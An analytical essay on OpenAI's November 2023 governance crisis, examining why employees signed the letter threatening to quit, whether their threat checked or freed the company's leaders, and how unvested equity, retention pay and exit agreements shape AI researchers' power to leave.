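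If the directors had waited until the share sale closed before dismissing Altman, they would probably have faced a similar revolt, though a less urgent one in the first few days. The staff would have had their cash and could not have accused the board of wrecking the deal. But they would still have owned far more shares than they had sold, and the value of those shares would have depended on whether the company stayed intact. They could also have better afforded to leave, so perhaps more of them would have been ready to carry out their threat to quit.

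The timing of the share sale probably made the staff act faster, and it gave some employees who had no strong feelings about Altman a reason to care. Their remaining units were worth much more than those they could sell, and gave them the same reason to care with or without a sale. Reports that money was behind the letter often don't distinguish between these two financial incentives.

### One employee's reasons to sign

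A hypothetical researcher is halfway through a four-year grant. At the $86 billion valuation, her units are worth $4 million. Half of them have vested, and she plans to sell $1 million of those to Thrive. She can earn the same salary anywhere, so only the equity differs. If most of the staff leave, her OpenAI units become worthless.

| What happens | Cash from the sale | Equity she holds afterwards | Total |
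|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns and the sale closes | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| Everyone moves, and Microsoft replaces whole stakes | None | $4 million | $4 million |
| Everyone moves, and Microsoft replaces only unvested equity | None | $2 million | $2 million |
| Everyone moves, and Microsoft matches only salaries | None | None | None |
| OpenAI collapses and she finds a job elsewhere | None | None | None |

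No outcome in the table is better for her than Altman's return. Even if Microsoft replaced her whole stake, she would have no cash in December and would be relying on an unwritten promise. She would also give up any further growth in OpenAI's value, which was nearly ten times as high by 2026. Microsoft's shares trade on an exchange, so she could sell them easily once they had vested, but she would still rather stay.

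She can still have good reason to sign a letter threatening to leave. Suppose she thinks the letter will raise the chance of Altman's return from 30% to 70%, and she values his return at $4 million and the outcomes without him at $1 million on average. The letter is then worth $1.2 million to her, which is 40% of the $3 million difference. Signing doesn't commit her to resigning, because the signatories wrote only that they "may" resign.

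But the letter can succeed without her name on it. If that benefit is divided evenly among 770 signatures, hers contributes about $1,600, so even a small risk can put her off. If only 20 people have signed, the directors could dismiss them all and carry on. A 5% chance of losing her $2 million in unvested equity would then cost her $100,000 on average, so she does not sign.

Once 600 people have signed, the directors cannot dismiss them without destroying the company themselves. If the chance that they single her out falls to one in 2,000, the expected cost is $1,000, which is less than $1,600, so she now signs. She does so because more people have signed, not because she likes Altman or Microsoft any more than before.

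The first people to sign must therefore have had stronger motives than hers, or less to fear. A senior researcher whom the company could not replace was unlikely to be fired, and someone who had already decided to leave had no reason to fear it. The executives' signatures made signing safer for everyone who worked under them. Sutskever's must have helped too, because the board was less likely to punish anyone once one of its four directors had sided with the staff.

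Each signature also makes the people who have already signed more likely to carry out the threat. If the other 600 do leave, our researcher would have no colleagues and worthless units if she stayed. She would then take Microsoft's offer, or Salesforce's, so she could have signed on Monday as a bluff, hoping never to leave, and still have left by Friday.

The threat could also have collapsed if the board had refused and only a few people had resigned on the first day, because everyone else would have had reason to wait and see. Microsoft's offer made that less likely. It gave employees the same place to go, so they could expect their colleagues to move with them. For that reason, Toner's remark about credibility makes sense even if hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft.

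### Why people signed

Employees and outsiders have suggested several motives: money, loyalty to Altman, fear that OpenAI would collapse, anger at a decision nobody had explained, pressure from colleagues, and fear of reprisals if Altman came back. Any one person could have had several of these motives, and each would have been a reason to sign on Monday. Looking at who acted first, what they asked for and what might have changed their minds helps to tell the motives apart.

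The most explicit testimony that money mattered came from an employee who told Business Insider, according to DailyAI, that Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars" depended on the outcome. If money was the main motive, people with large holdings should have been the keenest to sign, and the staff should have accepted any settlement that protected the company's value. The first prediction is almost impossible to test because about 97% signed, leaving too few non-signers to compare. The evidence on the second is mixed. Staff who cared only about their equity had no obvious need to make a settlement harder to reach by demanding that every director resign, though they might have thought that investors would insist on it. Money also cannot explain why three senior researchers resigned on the Friday, when nobody had yet publicly offered to replace their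 equity and their departure made the share sale less likely to go through.

Loyalty explains those resignations better, and it fits Scott's email, in which he described the employees who contacted Altman and Brockman as "expressing loyalty to them". But loyal employees should have been willing to follow Altman wherever he went, and by Monday he was going to Microsoft. The employees who told Business Insider they would have preferred another start-up were planning to leave without him. Loyalty was probably strongest among those who had worked closely with him and weaker among the hundreds who signed later.

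Fear of collapse is hard to separate from money, because in a collapse the staff would have lost their equity as well as their jobs and their research. The clearest case of someone motivated by this fear is Sutskever, who had just voted to dismiss Altman and can hardly have signed out of loyalty. Fortune (2026) reported that his stated aim was to keep the company going. Employees who feared a collapse should have been willing to accept another chief executive who could hold OpenAI together. Yet they rejected Shear within a day, although he offered to keep selling the company's models and had no history of quarrels with the staff. This counts against fear of collapse as their motive, unless they thought that only Altman could prevent one. That was reasonable to think by Monday, because Altman now had a place at Microsoft and could take his colleagues there.

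The signatories' stated motive was anger at the board's silence. They wrote that the directors had provided no evidence for their allegations and that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", PYMNTS reported. This wording proves little, because people worried about their shares might well choose to write about competence instead. But the complaint did have substance. Nadella, who ran the company's largest investor, also told the court that he could not get a straight answer from the directors.

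If anger was decisive, a convincing explanation should have reduced the number of signatures. The directors never tried to give one, although they had Sutskever's 52-page memo. If they had released part of it on the Saturday, the staff's response would have shown how much of the revolt came from not knowing why Altman had gone. People kept signing after Shear promised to investigate the process, which he said had "seriously damaged our trust", but employees who wanted to know the reasons had no cause to be satisfied with a promise to look into them.

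If some employees signed because of pressure from colleagues or fear of reprisal, we would expect a rush of late signatures from people who were privately reluctant. Sohail reported that some employees felt pressed to sign, and Toner's later claim about retaliation supports the same explanation. The Decoder noted that employees were posting running totals on Twitter during the day, so anyone who had not signed could see they were in a small and shrinking minority. However, the total would have risen even without pressure, because people needed time to hear about the letter and read it.

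An employee who signs because her colleagues have signed will do so whatever she thinks Altman's chances of returning are. One who fears reprisal has more reason to sign as his return becomes more likely, since he would then be running the company where she had refused to support him. Comparing when each person signed with the news from the negotiations might show which pressure was stronger. The later careers of the about two dozen people who never signed might also show this.

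Employees' motives for signing would also have affected what happened if the directors had refused again on the Tuesday. Employees who had signed to avoid standing out, or to stay on good terms with a chief executive who might return, would have had little reason to resign. Those worried mainly about their equity would have wanted Microsoft's terms in writing before they gave up anything at OpenAI. The people closest to Altman, who included some of the researchers OpenAI most needed, would probably have left first. How many others followed would have depended largely on how quickly Microsoft turned its assurance into contracts.

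## Did the threat check OpenAI's leaders, or remove a check on them?

The staff's threat to quit both checked OpenAI's leaders and removed a check on them. It stopped the directors, who are leaders too, from carrying through a decision they had prepared badly. But the directors were also the only people who could dismiss the chief executive, and their defeat showed every later board that dismissing him might provoke another such threat. The check on the directors was over within a week, while the deterrent to dismissing him has probably lasted, although no board has tested it.

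### The case for the staff

In the interpretation that favours the employees, they stopped a board that answered to nobody. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, make the legal case against the directors, whom they call "agents without principals". The directors chose their own successors, investors could not remove them, and the goal of benefiting humanity was too open-ended for anyone to reward them for pursuing it well.

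Critics of such boards usually expect them to give in to investors and do too little for the mission. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, and harm both the investors and the mission. Their one earlier example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000 on terms that let a self-appointing board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed. It also let the licensee keep selling the ice cream permanently.

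Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors dismissed Altman at least partly over safety and nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, but Altman returned and most of the directors lost their seats. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies. Sutskever testified that he left to pursue "a big new vision", however, which weakens that last point. The argument is also flawed more generally, because if the mission suffered, it was because the staff, Microsoft and other investors opposed the board and defeated it. The outcome shows that the directors misjudged their own strength, but not that they were wrong about Altman.

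The evidence of haste is stronger. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, several claims in the memo against Altman came from Murati alone, and Sutskever had not checked them with the people concerned. He said he had not thought to, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The claims may still have been true, but the directors were about to risk the whole company and had good reason to check them first.

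Nobody but the employees could have corrected the directors quickly. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that usually only the directors themselves and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, and a lawsuit would have taken months. On this view, the employees held the directors accountable, as shareholders do in an ordinary company. This defence is awkward, though, because the main danger to OpenAI that week was that its employees would leave.

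### The case for the board

OpenAI had told everyone involved that the mission came before profit. It warned investors that they could lose everything and should view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Its contracts with employees also described the nonprofit mission. On the second reading, employees who had accepted equity on those terms then used the company's dependence on them to overturn those terms.

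*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for people and companies that supply something a company cannot do without and also own a claim on its future profits. The chapter includes OpenAI's employees and Microsoft in this group. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their boards to withstand ordinary shareholders, who can sue or sell their shares but cannot stop the work. They then gave equity to people who could stop it. In most companies, employees have some reason to resist a drive for profit because it may lead to lower wages or layoffs. AI developers had little fear of either, and the value of OpenAI's equity had nearly tripled in about a year.

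The chapter takes the phrase "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the way companies lose their social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company that it plans to run less responsibly. A small shareholder may dislike the plan, but his few shares will not decide the outcome, so he does not feel responsible for it and sells. An OpenAI employee who cared about the mission was in a similar position. Her signature was unlikely to decide whether the board fell, so she could sign without feeling responsible for its removal.

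The chapter describes its account of November 2023 as partly speculative, and it gives money a larger role than the evidence on employees' motives supports. But its argument does not depend on greed, because whatever their reasons for signing, the people best able to shut OpenAI down stood to lose from any decision that put the mission ahead of profit. They would have had the same interest if Altman had been perfectly candid and the directors had wanted to slow down for safety.

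It is harder to say how much more secure the threat left Altman. The directors kept their legal power to dismiss him, and Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring largely reproduced the old arrangement. But under the company's charter, which they cite, shareholders other than the Foundation can remove some directors, so investors and employees with voting shares have a small formal power over the board that they lacked in 2023. A director who wants to dismiss Altman must also now take the probability of a walkout seriously from the start, which Sutskever did not do.

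### Could destroying the company serve the mission?

The two readings conflict most directly over a remark by Toner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". According to the *New York Times* account that Fried and Reiter use, a director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Sutskever identified that director as Toner. When a lawyer asked him whether she had said that destruction "would" be consistent with the mission, he agreed, and thought she had put it even more directly than he could.

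The milder version, which says "could" rather than "would", is almost certainly right legally, because a nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and OpenAI's business existed to serve that purpose. If the company were about to release something catastrophic, the directors' job would be to close it down. Kwon's principle, taken literally, would have made the survival of the business their first duty, contrary to what OpenAI had told its investors.

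The claim that OpenAI's destruction *would* serve the mission that week is much bigger, and it depends on where the researchers would have gone next. For a short time, the proposed merger with Anthropic gave the directors an answer. Sutskever remembered Toner as the most supportive of it. The merger would have put OpenAI under the leaders of a lab that Toner had praised in an article the month before. Sutskever had thought that article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. Executives who knew of the article could easily have taken her remark as a preference for a competitor.

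After the merger talks failed and Microsoft offered everyone a job, destroying OpenAI would have meant that Altman and the researchers carried on with similar work inside Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could overrule them. It is hard to see how that would have served the mission as the directors understood it. Toner's remark may have been defensible when she made it, but it was much less defensible by that Monday.

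Her remark also served as a bargaining position, whether or not she meant it to, because executives cannot pressure a board by threatening something the board does not regard as a loss. But the employees repeated the remark in their letter and took it to mean that a director might accept the end of their jobs, their research and their equity. This probably persuaded more employees to sign than it deterred.

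### Who chose the new directors

The employees' threat helped remove most of the board, but the employees did not choose the new members. On 21 November, Altman discussed candidates by text message with three Microsoft executives, Nadella, Scott and Smith. The trial made the candidates' names public in 2026, and GeekWire reported them. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a games industry veteran, but Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both candidates because of their links with Microsoft's competitors.

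Nadella's own suggestions included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. Musk's lawyer asked him why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem, and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from blowing up. This is a reasonable view for a major investor. GeekWire reported that in January 2023 Smith sent Microsoft's board a projection of a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment. But OpenAI's directors had a duty to see that AI was safe and benefited humanity, and an investor with no formal role in governance was helping to pick them on other grounds.

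Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. That evening Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Smith thought Summers "so mercurial" that he was "too risky a proposition". Altman replied that he would accept the arrangement, though he called it "bullshit", and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella offered to phone Summers, who got his seat. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Altman's irritation suggests that he was accepting a compromise with the old directors rather than simply picking his own supervisors.

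Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, concluded the next day that "the money won" and reported that both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats on the enlarged board. Altman got one, but Microsoft got only the right to send an observer, which it gave up in 2024 amid antitrust concerns. Still, the text messages are the best evidence that the threat to quit removed a check on OpenAI's leaders. The threat gave Altman a say in who would oversee him, and he privately consulted Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, when he used it.

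### When a firm's value lies in its people

Economists have long explained power inside a firm by ownership. No contract can cover every situation, and in the standard theory whoever owns the firm's assets decides what happens in the situations the contract leaves out. A worker who defies the owner of a factory loses the use of the factory. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, Rajan and Zingales identify access to critical resources as another source of power. Suppose a lab lets a new researcher work with its code, its computers and its best engineers. If she specialises in them, she becomes hard to replace and gains power without owning anything. If she makes no effort to learn, she gains none. Rajan and Zingales therefore argue that access can reward useful specialisation better than ownership does.

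*In Search of New Foundations* (Zingales, 2000) applies this way of thinking to companies whose main assets are their employees. The equipment in such a company is easy to buy elsewhere, so the right to control it gives little power over the people who use it. Zingales quotes the economist John Kay's remark that a visitor from another planet, watching how firms behave, would think the senior managers were the owners.

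His main example is the British advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi. In 1994 its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, proposed a generous package of share options for himself after several years of poor returns. US fund managers, who held 30% of the shares, were furious, and the shareholders voted the package down. Saatchi left, and several senior executives soon resigned. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, quotes one executive's resignation letter: "I am not leaving the company. The company has left me." The executives joined Maurice and his brother Charles in starting a rival agency, M&C Saatchi, which quickly won some of the old firm's most important clients.

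| | Saatchi & Saatchi, 1994 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had formal control | Shareholders, including fund managers with 30% of the shares | The nonprofit's directors, only a minority of whom could hold equity |
| What they did | Refused the chairman's share options | Dismissed the chief executive |
| Their complaint | Poor returns | Altman's lack of candour |
| Who took the leader's side | Several senior executives | Almost all the staff, and the main investors |
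| Where those people could go | A new agency of their own | Microsoft |
| What happened | They left and took clients with them | They stayed, because the directors gave way |

An advertising agency needs little equipment, so the Saatchi brothers could set up on their own. OpenAI's researchers needed computers on a scale that few companies can provide. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. An AI lab is therefore not quite the kind of firm that Zingales described. But Microsoft controlled the computers, not OpenAI's directors, and Nadella testified that he had also wanted to ensure access to the intellectual property from the partnership. The staff could therefore leave OpenAI and find much of what they needed at Microsoft.

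The directors controlled access to OpenAI and could in theory have locked out employees who joined the revolt. That might have worked against a few rebels, but locking out nearly everyone would have done the damage that the employees were threatening.

At Saatchi & Saatchi, investors opposed the chairman, and his colleagues defeated them. At OpenAI, investors wanted the chief executive back, so the directors faced pressure from employees and investors at the same time. The Saatchi case suggests that employees with valuable skills can check investors' power, but they are a much weaker check when both groups hold equity and want the same thing.

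The two losing sides also had different reasons to fear departures. Saatchi's shareholders kept control of their firm, but the departures hurt them because a smaller agency was worth less. A board worried about the pace of AI development might have been happy with a smaller OpenAI, but it had much more reason to fear that the staff who left would continue their work at Microsoft.

### Could a better-prepared board have held out?

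By the Monday, it was probably too late for the directors to prepare better. If employees had carried out their threat to quit, the directors, like Saatchi's shareholders, would have kept legal control of a firm without its most valuable people.

Chicago Booth's article says that Saatchi's directors acted too late and should have made the firm less dependent on two brothers earlier. It compares their task to that of a venture capitalist, who has to bring in other managers so that the founder is no longer central. It generally advises building ties that make people more productive inside the firm than outside it, the strongest of which are ties to colleagues. OpenAI had many such ties, but they connected the employees with one another and with Altman, and Microsoft's offer to hire everybody would have let the staff keep those ties after leaving.

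The board may have had nobody working for it who could test Murati's evidence or explain the decision to the staff. OpenAI had moved all the nonprofit's employees into the for-profit business in 2019, and Nadella knew of no full-time employee at the nonprofit before March 2026. Sutskever said he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley very often in 2023, and saw McCauley at OpenAI about as often as there were board meetings. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises research on foundation-owned companies, which suggests that keeping foundation directors apart from managers helps to stop the managers' commercial aims from taking over. But directors who keep their distance may also have no idea how the staff will react.

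Even with that board, a slower dismissal would have been easier to defend and might have gone differently. The directors could have interviewed the people named in the memo and found a successor willing to defend the decision in public. They could have given Microsoft more than a few minutes' notice, waited for the share sale to close, and told the staff their reasons on the first day. But every step except waiting would have meant telling more people. That would have increased the risk that Altman would find out, as Sutskever had feared, and made the dismissal easier to prevent.

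A board that managed all this could probably have replaced Altman over his conduct, because employees would have had a leader they knew, an explanation, and equity that was still worth something. Replacing him in order to give up revenue for safety would have been much harder, because an explanation can reassure employees who think the board acted on a whim but can't restore the value of their shares.

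### Did the staff have a better claim than the investors?

Zingales reports from his work with Rajan that it can be economically efficient to give formal control to people who already have a lot of power in practice, such as workers who can easily leave. He contrasts this with a survey by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who argue that control should go to outside investors because insiders can protect themselves by quitting and investors cannot. Zingales replies that investors may need protection without needing control.

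Both arguments are about the people who put work or money into a firm. OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to protect everyone else, who cannot escape the effects of AI by resigning or selling shares. Shleifer and Vishny's reasoning, if extended to the public, supports a board that acts for the public rather than for employees or investors. Fried and Reiter would object that the public did not choose OpenAI's directors and could not remove them.

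The employees' best claim to be a check on OpenAI's leaders is that they know things investors do not. They see how executives behave and what the models can do, and they would be among the first to notice a dangerous shortcut. They also made their demands in a public letter, while Altman and Microsoft discussed directors in private messages. But in November 2023 most of them knew very little about the matter in dispute, because they had not seen the memo. They had little basis for judging whether Altman had misled the board, though they were well placed to judge what losing him would do to the company.

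The employees' equity gives them no better claim than the investors have, since both groups had been told that the mission came first. It also makes their knowledge harder for outsiders to use, because when they say a decision will ruin the company, outsiders can't easily tell whether that judgment comes from their understanding of the work or their financial interest. They would be more persuasive if they threatened to leave over something that was making them richer.

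The board's formal power survived a later challenge because of two elected officials with no stake in the company. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left the nonprofit with a significant shareholding but no control over the business. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it decided to leave the nonprofit in control. Fried and Reiter write that the attorneys general had insisted on this.

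## Do unvested equity and retention pay weaken the threat to leave?

Unvested equity and retention pay weaken a researcher's threat to quit frontier AI work altogether far more than her threat to join a competing lab. She may have to forfeit millions of dollars if she leaves the field, but a new employer in it will often replace what she loses. Studies of other industries suggest that unvested equity mostly delays resignations. It also gives staff a reason to fight anyone who lowers the company's value. OpenAI's directors, for example, lowered it in November 2023 while a share sale was pending.

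### Three kinds of tie

How equity ties a researcher to a lab depends on whether it has vested and whether she can sell it. She loses unvested equity if she leaves, so it ties her to the job. She keeps vested shares wherever she works, but until she can sell them, her savings depend on how the company does. Shares that she can sell freely hardly tie her at all, because she can put the money elsewhere.

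| Equity | If she leaves | If the company's value halves |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested | She loses it | Her reward for staying halves |
| Vested, but not yet saleable | She keeps it | She loses half and cannot sell first |
| Freely saleable | She keeps it | She loses half of whatever she has not sold |

F, the equity a researcher would forfeit by leaving, normally includes only what has not vested. Vested shares count only if the company can cancel them or make them harder to sell after she leaves.

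Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. He had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the company went public and a lock-up, the waiting period that usually follows a listing, ended. "So I'm just stuck," he told Roytburg (2026, *‘I’m just stuck’*). The shares didn't stop him from leaving to start a company, or from writing the next morning that the frontier labs were overvalued and that colleagues who could sell in a tender offer should do so. But he described the shares as a huge part of his net worth and admitted that he worried about them. He had no quarrel with OpenAI over safety, so his case is only a weak test of whether holding such shares keeps critics quiet.

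### What happens when the company's value triples

Suppose a lab gives a new researcher an equity grant worth $4 million, a quarter of which vests each year. After one year the company's value has tripled, so she has $3 million in vested equity and $9 million in unvested equity. She earns $500,000 a year. A rival lab would pay her the same, and a university would pay $200,000.

If she stayed for the three years left on the grant, she would receive $1.5 million in salary and $9 million in equity, or $10.5 million in total. The rival offers a make-whole payment of $9 million, so she would receive the same amount there. At the university she would receive $600,000, which is $9.9 million less. Her vested $3 million makes no difference, because she keeps it in every case.

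Her employer now adds a retention grant of $3 million, which she receives only if she stays for the three years.

| Situation | Cost of moving to the rival | Cost of moving to the university |
|---|---|---|
| The company's value has not changed | None | $3.9 million |
| The company's value has tripled | None | $9.9 million |
| It has tripled, and the rival matches the retention grant | None | $12.9 million |
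| It has tripled, and the rival matches half the retention grant | $1.5 million | $12.9 million |

She would leave over a decision only if getting away from it were worth at least as much to her as the cost in the table. If the rival matches everything, any serious objection is enough. To leave for the university, she must object strongly enough to give up almost $13 million.

The retention grant might still keep her from joining the rival, which may decide that she is not worth another $3 million. But she would lose the full amount by going to the university, which cannot match it. Retention pay therefore deters people from leaving the industry more than from moving within it.

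This affects which objections researchers can afford to act on. A researcher who thinks her own lab is careless and a rival is more careful can move to the rival at little financial cost, so her employer has good reason to fear that she will. But if she thinks every lab is going too fast, joining a rival does little for her conscience, and leaving frontier labs altogether would lose her much more money.

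Rivals' offers to replace forfeited equity may only partly restore a researcher's freedom to quit. A rival usually pays in equity that vests over several years, so she would soon have unvested equity to lose at the new company too. Rivals also make these offers only to people they want to hire, and a well-known critic of the industry might not get one.

The figures also depend heavily on luck. If the company's value had halved instead of tripling, her unvested equity would be worth $1.5 million, and a new grant elsewhere could easily be worth more. Unvested equity therefore discourages leaving most at the labs that are rising fastest in value.

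### Can pay prevent a mass departure?

Employers can also design pay to weaken employees' threat to leave together. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) models companies where each resignation by a skilled employee makes the next more likely. In the model, the cheapest protection against such a chain combines fixed wages with pay that grows for those who stay when others leave, such as vesting equity or a shared bonus pool.

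A $100 million retention pool divided equally among 100 researchers pays each $1 million. If 50 leave and the pool stays the same size, the remaining 50 get $2 million each. Unvested equity works similarly, because people who leave forfeit it and those who remain own a larger share of the company.

The protection fails if the company's value falls faster than the number of people sharing it. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees expected the company to collapse, which would have made even a larger share worthless. This kind of pay should therefore work better against the loss of a few dozen people than against a walkout by nearly everyone.

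Hoffmann and Vladimirov also find that a company can reduce the risk further by giving identical workers different mixes of pay, so that a critical number of them stay. An AI lab could do this by giving generous retention grants to a small group of essential researchers. If that group is large enough to keep the main project going, a threat to leave by the rest of the staff would have little influence on the leaders.

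### Does equity favour speed over caution?

In the examples so far, the company's value is fixed, but many of the decisions that researchers might object to would change it. If a risky decision makes the company more valuable, equity should discourage staff from leaving over it. If a cautious decision loses the company money, equity should encourage staff to threaten to leave unless whoever made it reverses it.

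The same researcher holds $12 million in equity, $9 million of it unvested. The executives want to release a model before the safety staff have finished testing it, which would raise the company's value by 20%. Her holding would grow by $2.4 million, and leaving after the release would cost her $10.8 million in unvested equity instead of $9 million.

Now suppose that the directors delay the release and the company's value falls by 30%. She loses $3.6 million if the delay stands, which gives her a financial reason to join a threat to quit that might reverse the decision. She would also forfeit less by leaving than before, because her unvested equity has fallen to $6.3 million.

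Vested shares that a researcher cannot sell contribute to this bias, even though she would keep them if she left. They give her the same interest in the company's value, and she can't protect herself by selling before a cautious decision takes effect. Shares she can sell freely contribute to the bias only if she chooses to keep them.

But someone whose shares will take years to vest should also want to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company before then. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* makes this argument about fraud: shareholders' long-term wealth depends partly on stopping abuses before they grow, so employees with stock might be more willing to report them. The same could apply to an unsafe model likely to bring lawsuits or drive away customers. It applies much less to harm that would fall mainly on outsiders, or that might not happen until after employees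 had sold their shares.

The revolt at OpenAI fits the claim that staff will threaten to quit if anyone lowers the company's value, but it cannot prove that claim, because the employees had several other reasons to sign the letter. It is even harder to test whether equity keeps researchers from leaving when they think a lab is moving too fast, because those who stay for the money rarely say so.

### Evidence from other industries

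The clearest evidence that unvested equity keeps people in their jobs comes from an accounting reform. In December 2004, American standard-setters adopted a rule, FAS 123-R, that would make companies treat stock options as an expense, including unvested options they had already granted. Companies could avoid the charge on these older options by letting them vest immediately. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, studied executives at the 723 companies that did so. On average, the accelerated vesting let chief executives' options vest 19 months earlier and let those who left take another $0.8 million in options, about as much as they received in equity each year.

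A company might speed up vesting as a farewell present to a chief executive who was already leaving, so a simple comparison with other companies could have been misleading. Jochem and colleagues instead compared companies that faced different deadlines. Companies whose financial years ended between June and December had to act in 2005, while those whose years ended between January and May had until 2006. The companies had chosen these year-end dates long before anyone proposed the rule. Departures rose first among the companies with the earlier deadline, and a year later among the others.

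A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options that vested early raised the rate at which chief executives left voluntarily from 5% to 21.2%. Among a wider group of top executives, turnover rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. When a chief executive left, the company's shares fell by 1.5% on average, which suggests that investors saw the departure as a loss.

This is good evidence that forfeiture affects decisions to leave, but the size of the effect may not carry over to AI labs. The study covers executives of listed companies, who could sell their shares once vested. In a 2015 draft, Jochem and colleagues caution that their estimates apply to companies whose decisions depended on the deadline. AI researchers often have much more than $0.8 million at stake, which should make the effect stronger. But a researcher can find a similar job, with a make-whole payment, more easily than a chief executive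 can find another company to run. The effect is therefore probably weaker for moves between labs and may be stronger for departures from the industry.

Among companies that sped up vesting, those that lost executives raised the pay of their remaining executives by 11% on average, relative to those that lost none. A lab's leaders might respond to resignations in the same way, which would help researchers who wanted more money but not those who wanted a different policy.

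Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) found in *The Option to Quit* that when companies made large grants of stock options to much of their staff, annual turnover fell by about 2 percentage points while the options were vesting. If a fifth of employees normally leave each year and half of all employees hold options, departures among option holders fell by about 20%.

Turnover fell only when the stock market had done well since the grant. This supports the explanation that the options themselves kept people, because options are worth little after a bad market and give employees little reason to stay. But in the fourth year, when most of the options had probably vested, turnover rose enough to reverse 87% of the earlier fall, so most of the employees whom the options had kept were only delaying their departure.

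*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) found the same pattern in records of individual employees. Option holders were 88% to 239% more likely to quit shortly after a vesting date, and the options delayed their departures by three to five months. The pattern appeared only among people who left voluntarily.

A threat to quit over a particular model is useful only before the lab releases it. If a researcher delays quitting for five months until her next shares vest, the lab may have trained and released the model by then. Delayed resignations are also harder to interpret, because people leave just after their vesting dates rather than just after the decisions they objected to, and leaders can easily attribute the departures to money.

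These delays will not exactly match those at AI labs. Many technology companies vest equity every month or quarter after an initial period, so there may be no single date worth waiting for. New grants also usually overlap with old ones, so a researcher may have unvested equity to lose whenever she leaves.

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) comes closest to testing whether equity discourages objections. It examines companies accused of misstating their accounts. Misstatements usually make profits look better and raise the share price, so an employee with options gains for as long as the deception lasts. The sample covered 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, according to a summary by Posner (2016), a lawyer.

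Companies that misreported granted their ordinary employees options over an average of 2.49% of their shares during the misreporting, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. They granted less before the misreporting began and after it came to light. Misreporting companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted options over 1.37% of their shares, compared with 2.44% at those where nobody did.

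Call and colleagues conclude that companies use options to discourage whistleblowing, but accept that their evidence is circumstantial because they could not observe anyone's motives. A published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, finds it "puzzling in several respects" and calls for more research to rule out other explanations. For example, a fast-growing company might grant many options and also be tempted to exaggerate its growth, without intending to buy anyone's silence.

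A researcher at an AI lab would have a similar financial incentive, since exposing a dangerous shortcut may reduce the value of her own shares. But Call and colleagues studied reports of possible lawbreaking, and many disputes about AI safety are about decisions that are legal. They also studied whistleblowing rather than quitting. Their results support the claim that equity discourages people from objecting to profitable misconduct, but don't show whether it encourages people to threaten to quit when leaders are cautious.

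### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, leaving OpenAI could put even vested equity at risk. Exit documents obtained by the news site Vox and quoted by Hasnain gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested units, under a provision dating from 2019. Former employees also had to promise never to criticise the company, and even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it, according to a passage by Vox reporter Kelsey Piper reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

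A researcher who left quietly lost only her unvested equity, but one who wanted to explain her reasons in public could also lose any vested equity she had not sold. The researcher in the earlier example could have lost $12 million by speaking out, instead of $9 million. The agreements therefore discouraged people who left from saying publicly why.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that its leaders would handle advanced AI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement so that he could criticise the company freely. He wrote at the time that the equity he was giving up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth, and that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He was still only partly free to speak, because he remained bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

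After Vox's reports in May 2024 caused an outcry, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Business Insider reported that Vox then published a company document dated 10 April 2023 with his signature on it. The signature makes his claim that he had not known harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read every clause. Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the team had noticed the provision about a month earlier, and he took the blame for how long it had lasted.

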